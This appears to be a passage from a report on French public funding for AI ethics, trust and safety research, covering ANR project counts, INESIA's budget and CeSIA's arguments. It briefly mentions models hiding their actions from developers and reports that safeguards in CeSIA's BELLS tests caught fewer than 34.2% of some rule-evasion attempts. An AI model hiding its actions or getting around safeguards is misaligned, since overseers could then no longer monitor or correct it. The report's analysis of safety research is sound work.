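Ménissier counts 48 events organised, 75 conference and seminar contributions, 34 teaching activities and 45 publications. Of the publications, 28 were articles in peer-reviewed journals, ten of them internationally ranked. None of the seven doctoral students supervised within the chair had defended a thesis by the end of 2024. One had withdrawn, five expected to finish in 2025 and one had only started in January 2024.

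The final report is mainly a list of activities, including courses for engineering students and a study in which heart patients helped design information about their implants. Ethicists could plausibly affect technology in these ways, but the counts do not show whether any engineer or hospital made a different decision as a result.

Two other ANR projects applied ethics more directly to software. EthicAA studied ethical reasoning in autonomous agents, programs or robots that choose actions without a person approving each one. A chair at Télécom Paris worked on explainable AI to combat money laundering. Explanations are difficult there because investigators need to know why a model flagged a payment, but a bank generally may not tell customers that it has reported them.

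### AI and society

For 2026, the ANR selected 18 projects under axis H.15 of its generic call, which takes joint projects between computing and the social sciences. Only one, HYPER-DEC, led by Elsa Negre, has both AI and ethics in its title. It concerns decision-support systems that combine AI with citizen participation and the ethics of decisions. Among the others, Julien Figeac's POLARISATION studies political communication on digital platforms during elections, and TranScript, led by Jérémy Danna, combines human analysis and machine learning to study handwriting for forensic, educational and clinical purposes.

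Most of the others use computing to study something else, such as medieval abbreviations, elite swimmers or the tuning of old Breton instruments. Relevant work can be hard to spot from titles, but H.15 evidently covers computing and the humanities in general, and only a small part of it concerns AI's effects on society. Some work on those effects is also listed elsewhere, such as R2D2, on detecting deepfakes, which is under the security axis.

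The larger sums come from France 2030. The €35 million for PostGenAI@Paris, a Sorbonne cluster with ethics among its specialities, is more than eighteen times the combined grants of FAMOUS, DIKé and InExtenso. That money also has to cover the cluster's other research and teaching, so the amount for ethics must be considerably smaller.

To speed AI's spread, the state has also announced a social science call within PEPR IA, the national AI research programme. Given that aim, critics could say that France funds social scientists more to help people adopt AI than to question it. The call's listed subjects include ethics, law and work, so critical research would be eligible, but research on each subject could serve either purpose. For example, researchers studying work could examine how to persuade employees to accept an AI assistant, or whether the assistant makes their jobs worse. The winning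 projects would be better evidence of the call's purpose than the list of subjects, but it is unclear whether the call has taken place, who won or how much money was involved.

The Grenoble chair is a partial test of the same criticism. Its members spoke at events for companies such as the railway operator SNCF and the electricity distributor Enedis, and they helped design health technologies. They also published on voluntary servitude in an "algorithmic society", and one joined a debate on red lines for AI at an event held with trade unions. Public money for AI did not prevent them from questioning AI. The rule that keeps pure impact studies out of H.15 may be a bigger constraint, because proposals for such studies have to compete with every other subject on the social science panels.

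## How much of the money goes to AI safety and alignment?

The amount depends on how AI safety is defined. In the broad sense, it is research on preventing serious harm from any critical system that uses AI, such as a train's obstacle detector or a program that suggests drug doses. In the narrow sense, it covers only advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. Researchers in the narrow field study, for example, whether a model would help someone build a weapon or hide its actions from its developers. Alignment research, which belongs mostly to the narrow field, aims to make both current and more capable future AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

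French vocabulary makes the two senses harder to separate. CeSIA, a Paris non-profit also known as the French Center for AI Safety, notes that "safety" is usually translated as *sécurité* and "security" as *sûreté*. But the ANR lists *sûreté* next to transparency and fairness in its AI theme, where it probably means "safety". A search for either word will therefore return work on both accident prevention and cybersecurity.

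### Counting the 2026 projects

The ANR's list of winners for its 2026 generic call includes 34 projects under panel CE23, which covers AI and data science. Twenty of the grants go to young researchers, eight to collaborations between laboratories, three to projects involving companies and three to single teams.

The list gives only titles and coordinators, so this report sorts each project into one category by its title. A project counts as trust research if its title names a property such as explanation, verification, guarantees or privacy. It counts as alignment or safety research on general-purpose models only if its title names both such a model and a failure or harm to prevent.

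| Category | Projects | Share | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 9% | ExTrALex, LATCHEAM, VieLM |
| Robustness or certification | 3 | 9% | DAISy, SIGFM, TrustD3M |
| Fairness or privacy | 1 | 3% | TAILOR |
| Alignment or safety of general-purpose models | 1 | 3% | FABULEUX |
| Other | 26 | 76% | Brain signals, star systems, queues and so on |

About a quarter of the projects concern trust, and one, FABULEUX, concerns safety in the narrow sense. In that project, Florian Boudin's team will try to combat fabrications and misuse of large language models in scientific writing. General-purpose models do invent references, but this is far from the harms that most alignment researchers worry about. If the narrow sense required a risk of severe harm, no project would qualify.

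A looser rule would add SIGFM and VieLM, which both deal with large models, and UnderGround. UnderGround, led by Syrielle Montariol, is about the "grounding" of AI agents, which usually means tying a model's output to what is in its input. Better grounding makes an agent more reliable but also more capable, so the title alone isn't enough to classify the project. Including all three would bring the narrow share to four in 34, or 12%.

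Some titles are misleading. ARGUS is about systemic bias in the news, not in AI. SO-LAR is an "analysis of the risk landscape", but "risk" is the standard machine learning term for a model's expected error. Both are under "other". DAISy counts as safety research because its title includes verification, though its "dynamic agents" could be players in a mathematical game rather than chatbots.

The count may also miss safety work in projects with neutral titles, and it may include projects whose teams added "trustworthy" to the title because the call mentions trust. It covers only one panel in one year, and other panels fund related work. For example, the economics and management panel funded EVADE, a project on explainable voting with AI. Adding all four projects on the reserve list, including RAIsin, which covers privacy, fairness and explainability, would leave the trust share at 24%.

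The list does not include grant amounts. At the ANR's 2018–2024 average of about €470,000 per AI project, the 34 projects would cost about €16 million, and the single narrow one about €0.5 million.

The wording of the call fits this pattern. For 2027, the ANR's keywords for axis E.02, which the CE23 panel judges, include certification, ethics, explainability, robustness, transparency and responsible AI. They also include foundation models, generative models and "agentification", the development of systems that reach a goal with limited supervision. The call never mentions alignment, in either its keywords or its themes. An alignment team could still apply under "responsible AI", but it would have to persuade the panel that its work belongs there. The panel has funded several projects on fairness, which is also missing from the keywords, although it is in the themes.

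### What the state has set aside for model safety

Outside the generic call, the state included trust as a theme in PEPR IA, partly to stop AI from running out of control, but did not make generative AI a priority. Money specifically for evaluating models came later with INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government announced in January 2025.

INESIA brings together four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit with expertise in digital regulation. It has no legal structure of its own. The general secretariat for defence and national security runs it jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate.

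In November 2025, the Cour des comptes reported in an audit that €36 million was budgeted for model evaluation and security, part of a €221 million heading for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI. By 30 June 2025, the state had committed none of the €36 million and had not named a body to manage it. It had committed all the money for the other six lines under the heading, but those dated from 2021 to 2023, so the gap partly reflects INESIA's late start.

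INESIA's €36 million budget is about 3% of the €1.1 billion that the state planned to spend on its AI strategy in 2023–2025, and about 1% of the €3.4 billion that France 2030 as a whole had committed to AI by the end of 2024. Two lines under the same heading, for embedded AI components and advanced chips, total nearly €116 million, more than three times as much. Safety's share would be larger under a broad definition that also counted the heading's €18.4 million for DeepGreen, an open-source platform for embedded and trustworthy AI, and its money for facilities where developers can test products and check that they comply with regulations.

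Inria has since launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), published by a CNRS information service. That would pay for about 29 average ANR grants in AI, so it could matter a good deal in a field this small. It is unclear whether the money comes out of INESIA's €36 million, or whether the ANR will distribute any of it.

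INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after the announcement, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes an event where the institute presented research on how AI affects the security of critical information systems. Researchers who work on AI safety in the narrow sense study cyberattacks carried out with the help of general-purpose models, so at least part of INESIA's work probably counts as safety research. Alignment, however, is mainly concerned with how to make a model behave, rather than with testing what it can do.

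For the strategy's next phase, the Cour des comptes recommended that France make INESIA operational and adopt an international strategy on trustworthy AI, covering evaluation, safety, ethics and technical standards. It attached no sum to either recommendation and did not propose a research programme on alignment, though it did want public research to better anticipate changes such as AI agents.

The auditors also want the ANR to concentrate gradually on open calls such as the generic one, and this recommendation could matter more for the agency. If the government agrees, Inria or another body would probably run any future safety programme, and the amount of alignment research the ANR funds would depend almost entirely on what applicants propose.

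*Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government from the deputy Antoine Valentin in July 2026, cites a further €655 million for AI through France 2030, announced in June. He gives no breakdown, so safety's share is unknown. He also complains that France had no national AI coordinator for eight months, until March 2026. The vacancy may have delayed decisions, but it can't explain the pattern in calls that predate it.

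### A call that asked for safety

A joint call with Canada had two themes, generative AI and the security and safety of embedded AI, meaning AI built into devices such as vehicles. In *Canada-France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence*, NSERC, Canada's science and engineering research council, announced C$3,292,500 for the Canadian side of ten projects.

The winners' titles are in ANR's *Appel à projets générique*, the list for the 2025 edition. They fall into three groups:

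- **Safety or evaluation (two projects).** ProML is about machine learning models that carry proofs. REGARD is about robust evaluation of generative AI in real environments.
- **General methods (two).** GHOST covers the mathematics of generative models, and LSD covers the use of synthetic data.
- **Applications (six).** These use AI to forecast epidemics, steer sailing ships, study gastrointestinal cancers, combine brain data, analyse how people travel and find new drugs.

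ProML's title recalls an older idea in software, that a program should come with a proof the recipient's computer can check quickly. Its French coordinator is Caterina Urban, who also leads SAIF. REGARD, led in France by Pablo Piantanida, is closer to AI safety in the narrow sense because it deals with generative models. If the ten grants were equal, Canada would give the two projects about C$660,000 in total.

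Only one of the call's two themes covered safety. The other, generative AI, had no safety condition, so a team designing drugs could apply under it. This may help explain the low share of two in ten. A funder that wants safety research would probably need to require it rather than offer it as one option.

### Why is the share so small?

One possible explanation is that few researchers apply. The ANR publishes winners' names but not rejected proposals, and its data portal breaks down the generic call only by scientific axis, which is too broad to show how many proposals concern alignment. As indirect evidence, CeSIA said in its founding announcement that its course at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay was the only accredited university course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI. If so, few French students were learning the subject at university, and fewer still would have been ready to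 lead a project by 2026. This explanation seems likely, but the ANR could test it directly by publishing the number of pre-proposals by keyword.

French strength in formal methods could be another reason. Urban's role in both SAIF and ProML shows that a strong group can win money for trustworthy AI from several sources. The planners of PEPR IA also chose some areas because French institutions already had an advantage in them. Yet only one of the 34 project titles in the 2026 list mentions verification, and 26 of the projects have no stated trust aim. Formal methods therefore did not crowd alignment out of that list, though they help explain the form that French safety research takes.

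A preference for sovereignty and industry can explain why the narrow share is so small in the state's larger programmes, but not the whole pattern. The Cour des comptes described the aims of the €221 million heading as industrial policy for sectors in which France already has strengths, and components and chips received over half the money. The narrow share is also tiny in the generic call, whose definition of the AI priority has no industrial condition. Only three of the call's 34 projects belong to the category for work with companies.

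The work may also be funded elsewhere, for example through Inria's €13.5 million programme or at CeSIA. CeSIA's early funders included Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the EU programme Erasmus+ paid for some of its training camps. Its research includes BELLS, which tests safeguards, the programs that monitor a chatbot for attempts to get around its rules. Every safeguard tested did badly on at least one set of attempts, with detection rates below 34.2%. Such narrow safety research is almost absent from the ANR's list. But CeSIA had only eight employees when it announced itself, and INESIA had received no money by mid-2025. Other funders therefore cannot have been the reason for the ANR's small share in earlier years, though they may become one.

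The most plausible explanations are therefore too few applicants in the generic call and industrial priorities in the programmes that the state directs. These could reinforce each other, because researchers who see no dedicated funding have less reason to move into the field.

### CeSIA's case, and the reply

CeSIA argues that society is not prepared for general-purpose AI and that public institutions need to take its risks more seriously. It also worries that France's support for open-source AI could make AI easier to misuse and harder to control, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

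The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (May 2026) was a questionnaire on research funding, addressed to public and philanthropic funders and meant to inform discussions among G7 governments. Its introduction describes research on AI misuse in cyberspace as fragmented, short of resources and poorly connected to policy, and says that public-interest research on both AI safety and cybersecurity has far less money than private AI development.

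The comparison with private investment is true of most public research, so it doesn't show that safety gets too little. The questionnaire also gives no total for safety funding, but asks funders what proportion of their portfolios goes to the subject, which suggests that the organisers didn't have the total either. CeSIA stands to benefit from more funding for the field, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

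Its more telling questions to funders are about speed, including whether they award grants in under 30 days and run calls with no deadline. The ANR's generic call takes about a year from pre-proposal to the start of a project. That is tolerable for a mathematician working on optimal transport, but someone studying a weakness in a current chatbot may find that its developer has replaced the model by then.

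CeSIA also appeals to public opinion. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports a poll in which 62% of French respondents wanted AI directed above all towards safety, rights and ethics, and 21% towards performance and innovation. Three-quarters feared losing control of some AI systems. The Cour des comptes cites a separate survey in which 64% of French people had negative feelings about AI, compared with 54% of Germans. These answers show concern, but the poll reported by CeSIA grouped safety with rights and ethics, so it doesn't show how many people wanted more research on alignment rather than on, for example, discrimination.

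French researchers could reply that they already do safety research and that CeSIA's definition is too narrow. Detectors of unfamiliar objects on the road and proofs about collision-avoidance systems may save lives. These systems are in use or nearly so, whereas some of the risks that alignment researchers study are still hypothetical. Formal methods could also become useful for general-purpose models, as ProML and the SAIF team's work on transformers might eventually show.

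The reply is right that this work should count as French safety funding, and including it puts the share in the 2026 list closer to a tenth or a quarter than to 3%. The reply is less convincing as an answer to CeSIA's concern, because today's verifiers are still far from able to handle large language models. Verifiers also need a mathematical definition of the property they check. An engineer can define a safe distance between two aircraft, but nobody has yet written a definition of an honest answer that a verifier could use.
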